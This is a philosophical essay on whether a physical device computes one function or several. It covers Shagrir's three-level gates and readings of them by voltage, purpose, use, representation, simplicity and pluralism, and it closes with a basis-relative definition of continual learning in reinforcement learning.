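The grouping must be the same throughout a circuit, so the middle counts either as low at every gate or as high at every gate. Four P gates in a row are therefore either four ANDs or four ORs. But the chain S, P, S, P is four ANDs if the middle counts as low, and AND, OR, AND, OR if it counts as high. In the run below, each gate after the first receives the previous gate's output and one new input.

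| Gate | Inputs | Output | Middle counts as low (0) | Middle counts as high (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | middle, high | middle | 0 AND 1 = 0 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| P | middle, low | middle | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |
| S | middle, high | middle | 0 AND 1 = 0 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| P | middle, low | middle | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |

The last output is at the middle level, so the chain of ANDs gives 0 and the alternating chain gives 1.

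The same method works for longer circuits, and for circuits with memory if we group the stored voltages in the same way. Each gate is a separate physical part and responds correctly to all nine combinations of levels, as Chalmers's conditions require. The two automata have the same number of gates and the same amount of memory, so neither is a simplified fragment of the other.

If both inputs to S are at 3 volts, its output could also be 3 volts, which means 0, 0 → 0 on one grouping and 1, 1 → 1 on the other. A machine built from such gates could run two copies of the same automaton at once, each in a different state.

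Shagrir admits he has no mathematical proof that the method extends to automata of any complexity, and one of his examples doesn't work. He describes a gate that is meant to compute XOR if the middle level counts as low, and NAND, the opposite of AND, if it counts as high. When one input is high and the other is at the middle level, XOR requires a high output (1, 0 → 1) while NAND requires a low one (1, 1 → 0), and no gate can produce both. An inverter has the same problem, because a middle-level input would require a high output on one grouping and a low output on the other.

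This limits which pairs of automata a three-level device can implement, but it doesn't defeat the argument. A designer can avoid inverters by giving every value two wires, one for the value and one for its opposite. The circuit then needs only AND and OR gates.

A designer could also use more levels, as Shagrir suggests. Four levels are enough for any two functions. The levels can be written in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and grouped by the first digit on one reading and by the second digit on the other. A gate can then apply XOR to the first digits of its inputs and NAND to the second digits. For the inputs 11 and 10, XOR of 1 and 1 is 0, and NAND of 1 and 0 is 1, so the output is 01.

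The four-level gate is more powerful than P but less puzzling. Its two digits never affect each other, so it runs two programs side by side, as a laptop does when it plays music while checking for mail, except that the gate's programs share every wire. The readings of P are not independent, because a voltage that counts as 1 when the middle level is read as low must also count as 1 when the middle level is read as high.

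Someone might also object that P is really a three-valued gate, and that AND and OR are only simplified descriptions of it. Shagrir agrees that P is a three-valued gate, but points out that anything implementing its three-valued function also implements AND and OR. One could stipulate that only the most detailed automaton matters for having a mind, but he thinks this would be ad hoc, because a person would then no longer count as having a mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

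### Does wiring more parts together remove the ambiguity?

For labelling, whether a large system has fewer readings than a small one depends on what we count. We might expect it to have fewer, because a long message in cipher has fewer possible solutions than a short one.

| Inputs | Boolean functions | Self-dual functions | Most functions one device can yield with separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
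| 2 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 256 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 256 | 32 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 65,536 | 64 |

A self-dual function must give opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so choosing its outputs for half the rows of its truth table determines the rest. Such functions quickly become rare as the number of inputs grows. Fresco and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits. If we count one circuit for each self-dual function and one for each pair of duals, 6 of the 10 two-input circuits are ambiguous, and so are 120 of the 136 three-input circuits. They infer that if neurons work like Boolean gates, a structure containing many neurons is probably ambiguous, since a typical neuron has several thousand inputs.

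This calculation assumes every Boolean function is equally likely, which is a poor guide to what evolution or an engineer would produce. Fresco and colleagues claim only that the calculation shifts the burden of proof to anyone who thinks ambiguity disappears in larger systems.

The table also shows that the ambiguity is small. Exchanging all the labels at once gives at most one alternative function, however large the circuit. Labelling each terminal separately gives more, but each extra input only doubles the number of labellings, while it squares the number of possible functions. A five-input device can be read as computing at most 64 of the more than four billion possible functions.

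Relabelling internal wires changes the description of the steps but never the overall function, because each wire has the same label at both ends. Ten internal wires can be labelled in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, all of which give the same answers. Many of these labellings differ only in whether a step tests for a condition or for its opposite, and it is debatable whether that makes them different algorithms.

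Ambiguity of grouping is much more fragile, because every component that handles the middle level has to behave consistently under both groupings. There are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible gates with two inputs and three levels. Only 52 of them are consistent with both of the groupings that work for P, and only 21 of those have a non-constant output under both readings. A circuit assembled at random would almost certainly contain a gate that is inconsistent with at least one of the groupings.

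A device described by Papayannopoulos and colleagues shows how one system can compute several functions. It accepts inputs of 0 to 0.2, 0.4 to 0.5 or 0.8 to 0.9 volts, and its output in volts is the product of its two inputs. If voltages above 0.5 count as 1 and the rest count as 0, the device is an AND gate, because two inputs from the highest range give at least 0.64 and any other pair gives at most 0.45. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate. If we group the voltages more finely, it multiplies numbers, and with logarithmic labels it adds them.

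But suppose that two of these devices each output 0.64 volts and a third receives both outputs. The third device outputs about 0.41 volts, which counts as 0. Two 1s have produced a 0, so the AND reading fails, and the OR reading fails with it. The output is still the correct product, so wiring the three devices together rules out AND and OR but not multiplication or addition.

Shagrir accepts that physical systems may often implement only one automaton of a given complexity. He claims that someone could build a system that implements two, and the chain of S and P gates supports this claim. The chain gives no reason to think that brains implement two.

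Fresco and colleagues' example from nature involves labelling. Locusts have a neuron, the LGMD, that responds to objects on a collision course and typically initiates the animal's escape. One can describe the neuron's cell body as an adder or, with logarithmic labels, as a multiplier.

In living tissue, even the number of inputs may be unclear. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the physical facts do not determine whether a change in temperature is an input to a machine or interference with it. The designer of an artefact decides which it is, but a brain has no designer. Dennett concluded that one complicated piece of the world can be many different Turing machines at once.

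### Encoding and decoding maps

The examples so far concern voltages, but Wolpert and Korbel give a definition that also covers colliding balls, chemical reactions and brains. Let X be the set of physical states of a system and f the law by which they change. Let Y be the set of states of an abstract machine and g its rule. An *encoding* map φ assigns to each machine state y a set of physical states, and the sets for different machine states do not overlap. The system *emulates* the machine if, for every y and any two times t and t′,

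f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y)).

This is the simple mapping account's condition on transitions, stated for any length of time instead of a single step. The *decoding* map goes the other way, from physical states to machine states.

The condition applies to every machine state, so unlike the mapping in Putnam's proof, it covers runs that never happen. It is more lenient than Chalmers's definition in that it does not require a separate physical part for each component of the machine.

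P shows how two decoding maps can fit the same device. Both maps decode voltages above a threshold as 1 and the rest as 0, but the threshold is 5 in the first map and 2.5 in the second. The output always decodes to the AND of the decoded inputs under the first map and to their OR under the second. Wolpert and Korbel's central question is therefore which *set* of machines a given system emulates.

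They also consider restricting the maps so that the maps can't do any difficult computation themselves. One way is to require that a computer could work out the encoding and decoding in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This is a precise form of Aaronson's complaint about the chess-playing waterfall. It excludes many far-fetched readings, but it still allows both the AND and the OR reading, because swapping two labels or moving a threshold from 5 volts to 2.5 takes almost no computation.

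### Devices that compute two functions

Engineers have designed devices with more than one function, though most of these devices are unambiguous. *A Simplification Method of Polymorphic Boolean Functions* (Luo and Li, 2017) discusses *polymorphic* gates, whose function depends on conditions such as temperature, light or supply voltage. Some silicon gates of this kind compute NAND at one supply voltage and NOR, the opposite of OR, at another. Such a gate computes only one of these functions at a time. If we follow Dennett and count the supply voltage as a third input, the gate computes a single three-input function at both voltages.

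Other designs do compute two functions at once, by keeping them at different frequencies. *Parallel mechanical computing* (2024) describes a structure that differentiates a sound signal at its original frequency while integrating it at a lower one. It takes no longer than a version that performs one operation. *Spin Wave Neuroanalog of von Neumann's Microwave Computer* (2014) reports simulations of a single oscillator that computes NAND and OR together, again at two frequencies. Both designs illustrate Sprevak's point about signals that share the same space, and like the four-level gate, they use a separate physical quantity for each function.

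A slime mould comes closer to Shagrir's example. *Sensory fusion in Physarum polycephalum and implementing multi-sensory functional computation* (2014) reports how much the frequency of the organism's oscillations rose when researchers exposed it to heat and to oats. If a rise of at least 10 per cent counts as 1, the slime mould approximates an OR gate with heat and oats as inputs. If the threshold is 24 per cent instead, it approximates an AND gate on the same measurements. The match is imperfect because the responses to different stimuli overlap slightly.

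Unlike P, the slime mould has inputs and outputs of different kinds, so its output cannot serve directly as the input to another slime mould. Connecting them in a circuit would require a converter that turned heat on or off in response to the frequency. The organism would work as an AND gate in the circuit if the converter switched at 24 per cent, and as an OR gate if it switched at 10 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether such a connection can determine what a device computes. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, uses simultaneous implementation to argue that representation determines it.

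## What could make one reading the correct one?

A converter attached to the slime mould would respond to some differences in its oscillations and ignore others. Whether that could make the organism an AND gate depends on what determines which computation a system performs. Philosophers have proposed physical behaviour, purpose, use, meaning and simplicity, and some deny that there has to be a single correct reading.

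Two devices from the previous section can serve as test cases. The two-level gate computes AND if high means 1 and OR if high means 0, so its labels are ambiguous. The three-level gate P computes AND if the middle level counts as low and OR if that level counts as high, so the grouping of its levels is ambiguous.

### Voltages alone

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation without representation*, proposes classifying computing devices only by their physical behaviour. He describes a device by its *digits*, the discrete physical states it handles, and its *processors*, the parts that turn digits into other digits. The two-level gate has two digits, the low and high voltages, and one processor. On his account, four rows of voltages fully describe its computation, without labelling either voltage 0 or 1.

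Dewhurst compares this gate with its mirror image, whose output is low only when both inputs are low. Either could serve as the AND gate in some machine, because an engineer may let a low voltage mean true. Within a single machine, we can still tell them apart, because when one input is low and the other is high, the first gate outputs low and the second outputs high. Dewhurst thinks a computational description has to capture only this difference. Which of the two is "the AND gate" is a question about logic, and it has no answer until someone assigns truth values to the voltages.

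Dewhurst treats P the same way. It has three digits and nine rows, and both the AND reading and the OR reading come from merging two of the digits. He regards the merging as a choice we make when describing the gate. His criterion therefore removes both ambiguities, but it does so by leaving AND and OR out of the description.

As a result, the criterion does not determine which algorithm a device runs. In an example Dewhurst takes from Shagrir, P works alongside another three-level gate, the one that computes XOR if the middle counts as low and OR if it counts as high. If the middle counts as low, the pair adds two binary digits. P outputs the digit to carry and the other gate outputs the digit to write, so 1 and 1 produce 10. A pair of ordinary two-level gates can do the same addition. Dewhurst grants that the two pairs seem to run the same algorithm, but he counts them as computationally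 different because one uses three types of digit and the other uses two. He concludes that whether two systems run the same algorithm is a separate question from whether they perform the same computation. This is consistent, but it does not answer the question about algorithms.

This view also makes it hard to see how differently built machines could compute the same thing. Fresco (2021), in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation*, describes a hydraulic gate that works with water flows of 0.1 to 0.5 and 1 to 1.5 litres per second. Its output is in the higher range only when both inputs are. Computer scientists would normally say it can compute the same function as an electrical gate with the same pattern, but Dewhurst's criterion classes the two as different. Fresco and colleagues add that it also separates an AND gate running at 0 to 10 volts from one running at 50 to 100 volts.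 The criterion also groups together gates that engineers distinguish, since an AND gate in one machine and an OR gate in another may have the same table of voltages.

Dewhurst admits that, taken to its extreme, his argument implies that no two devices are computationally equivalent, because no two are physically identical. He suggests letting experts decide that voltage matters and temperature does not, and notes that the study of the heart and blood vessels faces the same problem, since no two people's are identical. He also suggests counting only the physical differences that the device's own processors can detect. This is more promising because it depends on the device rather than on experts. But a device made of water pipes can detect the same number of differences as one made of wires, so this suggestion moves away from classifying devices by their physical properties alone.

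According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker expect fundamental physics to resolve every ambiguity of this kind. Percy (2024) notes in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* that Hemmo and Shenker's theory identifies the mind with certain physical properties of the brain, not with a computation. A computational functionalist therefore cannot use their solution.

### What the device is for

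The *mechanistic account* classifies computations by function, in the sense that the heart's function is to pump blood. Philosophers call this a *teleological function* to distinguish it from a mathematical one. A thing with a teleological function can fail to perform it, so a gate that gives the wrong output has miscomputed. Gualtiero Piccinini, who developed the account, writes in the blog post *Computation without Representation* that its main claim is that a device's functional properties determine which computation it performs, even though people can assign meanings to its states.

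Dimitri Coelho Mollo's version keeps most of Dewhurst's approach but again allows physically different machines to perform the same computation. As Fresco explains it, two voltages belong to the same class if the device responds to them in the same way. The two-level gate and the hydraulic gate each distinguish two classes and respond to them in the same pattern, so they perform the same computation. The account also requires a computing system to have a teleological function, which excludes tides and hurricanes.

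On this view, the choice between AND and OR for the two-level gate is still a question about logic, not computation. P responds differently to three levels, so it computes a three-valued function. Coelho Mollo removes the ambiguity of grouping by always choosing the finest grouping the device is sensitive to.

The first of Fresco's two objections is that the classes depend on which behaviour one has already decided to explain. Saying that a gate's output is high only when both inputs are above a threshold already describes AND. In P's case, someone explaining why a connected lamp lights only when both inputs are high needs two classes, while someone predicting the output voltage needs three.

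Fresco also objects that the view separates what a system computes from the explanations scientists give. Neuroscientists explain a locust's escape partly by saying that one of its neurons multiplies. Coelho Mollo would have to say that the multiplication belongs to a mathematical model of the neuron, not to what the neuron computes. He can accept this, since an explanation may mention more than the computation, but doing so makes his notion of computation less useful to the scientists who rely on it.

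Piccinini gives more weight to context. According to Dewhurst, Piccinini concedes that a device like P implements several computations and holds that the context determines which of them best explains what is going on. Shagrir describes the relevant context as fairly narrow; it may be the keyboard and display for a computer, or the sensory receptors and muscle fibres for a nervous system. If an engineer installed P so that a factory press would run only when two switches were fully on, the middle level would count as low. The engineer's plans would probably also determine the labels.

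Brains do not come with plans, but Papayannopoulos and colleagues list several views of what gives a system its goals, including evolution, learning and its present dispositions. On an evolutionary view, a neural circuit has the function of doing whatever led natural selection to preserve it. But selection is sensitive only to differences that affected survival or reproduction. If it never mattered to an animal's ancestors whether a circuit's middle level worked like its low level or its high one, their history would not settle which of the two to group it with. Making functions depend on history also has the odd consequence that a perfect copy of a brain that came together by chance would have no functions and so would not compute anything. An account based on present dispositions avoids this, but it has to explain which of the brain's many present effects are its goals.

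The same question arises for an artificial neural network, whose internal parts nobody designs individually. Training repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce errors on a set of examples. One could treat training as a kind of selection and say that a part's function is whatever effect led training to retain it. But such training usually measures errors only in the network's final outputs. If two ways of grouping a unit's activity account equally well for its contribution to those outputs, the training history gives no reason to prefer either. The training history is therefore a better guide to what the whole network is for than to what its parts compute.

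### What the surroundings respond to

Fresco thinks that what happens at a system's receptors and muscles is sometimes not enough to settle what it computes. In his "long-arm" account, a computation's inputs and outputs can be things in the outside world. The general idea is to look at what a device's states do in its wider surroundings, and to treat two outputs as different only if something there responds to them differently.

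Suppose we connect P to a lamp that lights above 5 volts. Only a high output lights it, and P gives a high output only when both inputs are high. If we replace the lamp with one that lights above 2.5 volts, a middle output is enough, so the lamp stays dark only when both inputs are low.

| Inputs to P | Output of P | Lamp that lights above 5 volts | Lamp that lights above 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
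| low, low | low | dark | dark |
| low, high | middle | dark | lit |
| middle, middle | middle | dark | lit |
| middle, high | middle | dark | lit |
| high, high | high | lit | lit |

The choice of lamp also settles how to group the inputs. For the first lamp, low and middle belong together, because changing an input from low to middle never affects the light. For the second lamp, middle and high belong together for the same reason. If a lit lamp means 1, the gate computes AND with the first lamp and OR with the second.

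But the lamp's response doesn't establish that light means 1. "The lamp is lit if both inputs are high" and "the lamp is dark if at least one input is not high" describe the same wiring, but the first sounds like AND and the second like OR. So in this case wide use settles the grouping but not the labels. Papayannopoulos and colleagues report that Piccinini, as well as Fresco and Miłkowski, think the functional clues that settle the grouping can also settle the labels. Those clues would have to include more than a difference in response. One might be the lamp's purpose, for example if someone installed it to show that both inputs are high.

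Shagrir argues that the surroundings may be ambiguous too. Suppose a device's output controls a robotic arm, which stays still at the low level, moves a little at the middle level and moves a lot at the high level. To decide whether the middle level counts as low, we have to decide whether a small movement counts as moving. Defining the outputs in physical terms would avoid this problem, but then a robot with metal arms could never perform the same computation as a human being.

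Sometimes we can answer Shagrir by tracing the system's effects further. If only a large movement opens a door, and nothing else depends on the arm, the small movement should be grouped with staying still. In other cases, every later effect may preserve the distinctions between all three levels, which would favour the three-valued reading. If we connect P to both lamps at once, the AND and OR readings are both in use.

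How far to follow the effects is not obvious. Percy describes a laptop that displays a mathematical question to a robot, which reads the screen, works out the answer and says it aloud. For a blind user, who hears the answer but cannot see the screen, the output that matters comes from the laptop and robot together, while for an engineer testing the laptop, it is the image on the screen. Percy concludes that physics does not determine a single boundary between a system and its surroundings.

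Even so, looking outside a component is often the natural next step for a scientist. Suppose a scientist wants to explain a neuron's behaviour by the function it computes, but two functions fit its inputs and outputs equally well. Fresco and colleagues argue that the scientist should look for further evidence, such as the properties of neighbouring neurons. They object that saying only that the neuron computes "AND or OR" would be less informative than either answer alone and would end the investigation too early. For the locust's neuron, evidence about whether its inputs are logarithms could help decide between adding and multiplying.

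They also speculate that ambiguity could be useful to a brain. One structure might serve several tasks, each using a different one of the computations it makes available, so the brain could do more with a limited number of neurons.

### What the states represent

On the *semantic account*, which Mark Sprevak and Shagrir defend, what a device computes depends partly on what its states represent. The device's physical organisation limits the possible readings, and representation selects among them. This directly addresses the ambiguity of labelling, since the two-level gate is an AND gate if its high voltage represents true and an OR gate if it represents false.

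Knowing what the states represent can also settle how to group the levels. In the three-level pair of gates that adds binary digits, counting the middle level as high turns both gates into OR gates, so both output the same digit. If we know that the states represent numbers and that the pair is adding them, we must therefore count the middle level as low.

Shagrir argues that something has to select the function a device computes from all those it implements. The physical structure cannot do this because it is the same for every reading. But this does not show that content does it, since the device's teleological function or its use could do it instead. Shagrir's 2022 book discusses this objection under the heading "Externalism Without Content".

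The content also has to be of the right kind. Suppose a high input to the two-level gate indicates that a car door is shut and a low input indicates that it is open. A high output then indicates that both doors are shut, which is an AND of facts about shut doors, and a low output indicates that at least one door is open, which is an OR of facts about open doors. Knowing that the voltages carry information about doors therefore does not tell us which function the gate computes, because for that the voltages must represent truth values. Papayannopoulos and colleagues note that the standard examples concern *formal* content, such as truth values and numbers, and it is unclear what would make a neuron's signal represent "true" instead of "false".

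Ordinary content helps more in distinguishing adding from multiplying. If a signal represents an object's size, we can measure whether the signal grows in proportion to the size or to its logarithm. If it grows with the logarithm, adding two signals amounts to multiplying the sizes they represent.

A laptop's states can get their meanings from programmers and users, but a theory of mind may not be able to take representation for granted. Shagrir says that a computer scientist can appeal to goals and to what makes a machine convenient, but a functionalist who hopes to explain minds in other terms cannot. Dewhurst, citing Piccinini, warns of a vicious circle in which computation determines content and content determines computation.

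Percy thinks the problem is worse for theories of experience. If a brain's computations got their meaning from an observer, the observer's own experience would need another observer, and so on without end. One person could also change whether another was conscious just by interpreting her differently. Percy notes that Shagrir himself presumes that the content of our brains' computations does not depend on how an outside observer interprets them.

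A defender of the semantic account therefore needs a theory of representation that does not presuppose minds. According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, most philosophers think that a state represents something only if it has the function of tracking or standing for it. If they are right, the defender must also answer the questions about what gives parts of a brain their functions. And if facts about function and representation largely explained why a system has a mind, it would be misleading to say that the right computation is enough for one.

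### The simplest or most natural reading

Putnam's reading of the rock seems contrived because it groups physical states that have nothing in common. One response is to allow only natural groupings. Shagrir discusses two proposals of this kind. Peter Godfrey-Smith requires that the states in a group be physically similar and that separate variables correspond to independent parts of the system. Matthias Scheutz requires us to choose a physical theory first, such as the theory of electrical circuits, and to use only the groupings it provides.

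These requirements help rule out computational readings of the rock, but P can satisfy them. Low and middle together form one unbroken range of voltages, and so do middle and high. Scheutz also requires that an implemented automaton be no more complex than the system's *characteristic automaton*, which captures the system's whole causal structure relative to the chosen grouping. P's characteristic automaton is the three-valued gate, and implementing that gate also means implementing AND and OR, so both readings meet this requirement.

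The choice of physical theory also matters. Shagrir cites a proof by Cristopher Moore that a single particle bouncing between mirrors can, in principle, perform any computation a universal computer can. The binary digits of the particle's coordinates serve as the computer's memory. Whether the particle counts as a computer then depends on whether the chosen theory distinguishes positions finely enough to separate those digits. An engineer can choose whichever theory suits the job, but a functionalist needs a reason for the choice that does not refer to anyone's purposes.

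Another response is to prefer the reading whose mapping has the shortest description. A standard measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object in a chosen programming language. The mapping "above 5 volts is 1, otherwise 0" has a short description, while Putnam's has a long one if the only way to state it is to list the automaton's states one by one.

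However, this criterion does not settle the reading of either gate. For the two-level gate, "high is 1" and "high is 0" are equally long in any ordinary notation. For P, the result depends on the language. The AND reading has a threshold of 5 volts and the OR reading has one of 2.5 volts. In volts, "5" is shorter than "2.5", which favours AND. In half-volts, the thresholds are 10 and 5, which favours OR.

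There is a limit to how much the language matters. If K_A(m) is the length of the shortest program for a mapping m in language A, and K_B(m) is its length in language B, then for every m

|K_A(m) − K_B(m)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the two languages but not on m. The reason is that a program in one language can run in the other if we put a translator in front of it, and the translator always has the same length. If c is a few thousand symbols, it makes little difference when one mapping needs billions of symbols more than another. But the two readings of P differ by a symbol or two, so the choice of language can decide between them.

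Preferring short mappings also favours trivial computations. The shortest mapping sends every physical state to the same symbol, and under it any system implements the one-state automaton, whose only rule is to stay in that state. To avoid this, the criterion must also reward a reading for predicting the system's behaviour. One way is to choose the reading that minimises the total length of the mapping, the automaton's rules and the extra data needed to reconstruct the system's recorded behaviour.

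If each voltage is recorded as low, middle or high, a long enough record will favour the three-valued reading of P, because the AND and OR readings each lose one of the distinctions. If the record shows only whether a lamp was lit, a two-valued reading will do better. If it gives every voltage to the nearest millivolt, even the three-valued reading leaves out most of the detail. The criterion can rank readings once someone has decided what a reading should predict, but that decision is close to the choice between readings that the criterion was supposed to settle.

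### Accepting every reading that passes

*Pluralists* hold that every reading that meets the rules for implementation is true. On this view, the two-level gate computes both AND and OR, and P also computes its three-valued function. Someone designing a lamp for P may need only the AND reading, while someone repairing P needs all three levels. Their interests determine which description is useful to them, but all the descriptions remain true.

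Papayannopoulos and colleagues count Chalmers and Jonny Lee as pluralists. Lee holds that internal functions, wider functions and representations can each support a different way of classifying computations. According to Percy, Sprevak has also defended a form of pluralism, based on the variety of perspectives scientists find useful.

On a stronger view, *perspectivalism*, what a system computes depends partly on the perspective from which someone explains it. Coelho Mollo argues in *Against Computational Perspectivalism* that some versions of this view are the same as existing views that don't appeal to perspectives, and that the others give an implausible account of physical computation. This argument is less of a problem for a pluralist who thinks the readings are true whether or not anyone is interested in them.

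For engineering, pluralism seems the most reasonable position. A gate that satisfies two descriptions causes no problem in a circuit, and engineers can switch between the descriptions without contradiction. Pluralism still needs rules strict enough to exclude Putnam's rock, but it accepts every reading that passes them. A computational functionalist who adopts pluralism must therefore accept every mind that a permitted reading describes.

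### Identical devices in different surroundings

Some of these criteria depend only on facts about the device, while others depend on its history, its users or the things connected to it.

| Criterion | Two-level gate | Three-level gate P | Facts from outside the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltages alone | One pattern of voltages; AND or OR is a separate question | Three-valued | None |
| Finest differences in response | One pattern; AND or OR is a separate question | Three-valued | Only to establish that the device has the function of computing |
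| Purpose in the containing system | AND or OR, if the purpose settles the labels | Depends on the purpose | Design, evolution, learning or immediate context |
| Wide use | Still ambiguous | Depends on what responds to the output | The things that respond |
| Representation | AND or OR, if the voltages represent truth values | Depends on the content | Usually users, history or the things represented |
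| Shortest mapping | A tie | Depends on the language and on what is to be predicted | A language and a standard of prediction |
| Pluralism | Both AND and OR | AND, OR and three-valued | None for truth; interests for usefulness |

Suppose two copies of P are physically identical, but one controls the lamp that lights above 5 volts and the other controls the lamp that lights above 2.5 volts. If use determines the grouping and light means 1, the first copy computes AND and the second computes OR. Swapping the lamps would swap the computations without changing anything inside either gate. The same holds for algorithms with several steps. One chain of S and P gates could perform four ANDs in a row, while an identical chain elsewhere alternated between AND and OR.

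Shagrir calls his version of this idea *computational externalism*. He argues that computational theories of cognition must refer to the individual's environment. Dewhurst disagrees, because he thinks two identical devices always perform the same computation and the surroundings affect only which logical or mathematical description we give the computation.

*Miscomputing Individualistically* argues that externalists have difficulty accounting for miscomputation. The difficulty could arise, for example, with a lamp that should light above 5 volts but has worn so that it lights above 2.5. If the lamp's actual response determines what P computes, P has changed from an AND gate to an OR gate and is making no mistakes. An engineer would say that the equipment is broken. An externalist can agree by appealing to how the lamp is *supposed* to respond, but then what P computes depends on purpose and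 not on use alone.

Externalism is not very surprising if what a system computes is like many properties of tools. Only one of two identical pieces of metal may be the key to somebody's house. Externalism is harder to accept if running the right algorithm is sufficient for an experience, since two identical brains with identical activity could then have different experiences because of their histories or surroundings. Shagrir considers a version of Piccinini's proposal on which an automaton gives rise to a mind only if it interacts with external events in the right way. He thinks this position is viable, but says it abandons the claim that implementing the automaton is enough for a mind.

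A functionalist might reply that a neuron's surroundings are mostly other neurons, whose responses could determine what it computes. Two identical brains would contain identical neurons with identical neighbours, so external criteria could apply to the parts of a brain without making the whole brain's computation depend on the outside world. This works only if the connections within the brain rule out every alternative grouping. The connections in the chain of S and P gates do not, because each gate passes on a signal that fits both groupings, and the ambiguity remains until something outside the chain responds to the last output. The count of three-level gates suggested that most circuits do not allow two groupings throughout, so the reply may succeed for real brains even though it fails for some possible machines. It helps less with labelling, because one can swap the labels throughout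 a network of any size without changing any connection.

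## Is a system learning, or following a fixed policy?

People can disagree about what a logic gate's voltages stand for. But even when they agree about what all of a system's states stand for, they can still disagree about whether it learns. One person may describe a machine as revising its policy in light of experience, while another describes it as following a single fixed policy that takes past experience into account. A theorem from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, shows how freely one can choose between such descriptions.

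### Learning as switching between policies

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) wanted to define what it means for a system never to stop learning. They use "agent" in the thin sense, to mean a policy, which they write as a function λ from histories to probabilities of actions. They call a history *realizable* if it can occur when a given agent acts in a given environment.

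To describe an agent as learning, we first choose a *basis*, which is any non-empty set of policies. A *learning rule* σ then selects one policy from the basis after each history. The basis *generates* the agent if some learning rule reproduces its behaviour exactly, which means that for every realizable history h

λ(h) = σ(h)(h).

Here σ(h) is the policy that the rule selects after h, and σ(h)(h) is what that policy does after h. For a neural network, the basis could contain one policy for each possible setting of the *weights*, which are the strengths of the network's connections. The learning rule could be gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce errors.

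Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent and any environment, infinitely many bases generate the agent without containing it. They exclude bases that contain the agent because these can generate it without any switching. The proof numbers the realizable histories. One policy copies the agent after even-numbered histories and does something else after odd-numbered ones, and a second policy does the reverse. Neither policy is the agent, but a rule that picks whichever one copies the agent after the current history reproduces the agent's behaviour. Three policies that take turns in the same way give another basis, four give another, and so on.

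They also define what it means for an agent to stop learning. An agent λ *reaches* a basis if, after some realizable history h, it matches a single policy λ_B in the basis from then on, so that λ(hh′) = λ_B(hh′) for every realizable continuation h′. If a basis generates an agent that never reaches it, the agent is a *continual learner* relative to that basis.

The bases in the proof are as contrived as Putnam's reading of the rock, because one must know what the agent does before constructing them. But simpler bases can also lead to opposite answers.

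### Win-stay, lose-shift

A two-armed bandit is a gambling machine with two levers, called arms. Suppose both arms pay on some pulls and not on others. An agent pulls the left arm first, then repeats its last choice after a win and switches arms after a loss. Psychologists call this strategy *win-stay, lose-shift*.

The first basis contains the policies "always left" and "always right". The second contains "always left" and "start right, then repeat wins and switch after losses". The table shows which policy a learning rule would select from each basis during one run.

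| Pull | Arm | Result | Selected from the first basis | Selected from the second basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | win | always left | always left |
| 2 | left | loss | always left | start right, then repeat wins and switch after losses |
| 3 | right | win | always right | same as pull 2 |
| 4 | right | loss | always right | same as pull 2 |
| 5 | left | loss | always left | same as pull 2 |
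| 6 | right | win | always right | same as pull 2 |

The agent never stops learning relative to the first basis. The arm it is pulling may always fail, which would make it switch, so neither "always left" nor "always right" matches everything it might go on to do. Relative to the second basis, it stops learning after one pull, because "start right, then repeat wins and switch after losses" differs from the agent only in its first move. Both descriptions imply the same behaviour after every history, so no behavioural experiment could favour one over the other.

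Which bases the agent reaches also depends on its environment. If the right arm always gave a reward, the agent would switch to it after its first loss on the left and stay there, so it would reach the first basis as well.

The construction used for the second basis works for every agent. The new basis has two policies. The first shares the agent's first action but differs later, and the second differs from the agent only in its first action. Switching from the first policy to the second after one step generates the agent. So even a system that keeps improving for years finishes learning after one step relative to some basis that doesn't contain it.

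We can also make a system that ignores its experience look like a continual learner. Suppose an agent always pulls the left arm. If the basis contains the policies "left on odd pulls, right on even pulls" and "right on odd pulls, left on even pulls", we can describe the agent as using the first policy on odd pulls and the second on even pulls, so it never settles on either.

Even hardware as simple as the lamp with a push-button can play win-stay, lose-shift, if *off* means left, *on* means right and every loss presses the button. We could call the switch's position a learned preference that each loss revises, or the current state of a fixed two-state automaton. Unlike the readings of the three-level gate P, these descriptions group and label the lamp's states in the same way. They differ only in which part of the process counts as the policy and which part counts as learning.

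### Is the basis arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues accept that an agent can be a continual learner relative to one basis and not another. Whether a problem counts as a continual learning problem also depends on the basis, because they define such a problem as one whose best agents are all continual learners. Adding those best agents to the basis is usually enough to make the problem no longer continual.

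They give two reasons why this does not make the definition empty. First, they conjecture that any definition of continual learning will need an arbitrary reference point. Second, they argue that the choice is not arbitrary in practice, because designers choose a class of policies they can feasibly build, such as the possible settings of a particular neural network, and a method of searching that class.

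One of their simulations shows how useful a natural basis can be. The environment was a grid with ten possible layouts of walls and rewards, and the layout had a 0.001 chance of changing at each step. The agents used *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. One agent adjusted its estimates at a constant rate, while the other gradually stopped adjusting them. Over 250 runs, the agent that kept adjusting earned more reward. Relative to the basis of policies that such estimates can produce, that agent continued to learn and the other stopped, which explains the difference in their rewards.

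This is a good answer for engineers, and later papers such as *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) have adopted the definitions, including the basis. But it relies on the designer's plans, so it has the same limit as the proposal that a gate computes whatever its designer intended. It doesn't cover a locust, because nobody chose a class of policies for it. Even with a fixed basis, no general method can determine whether an agent ever reaches it, because Abel and colleagues prove that this problem is undecidable, like the halting problem.

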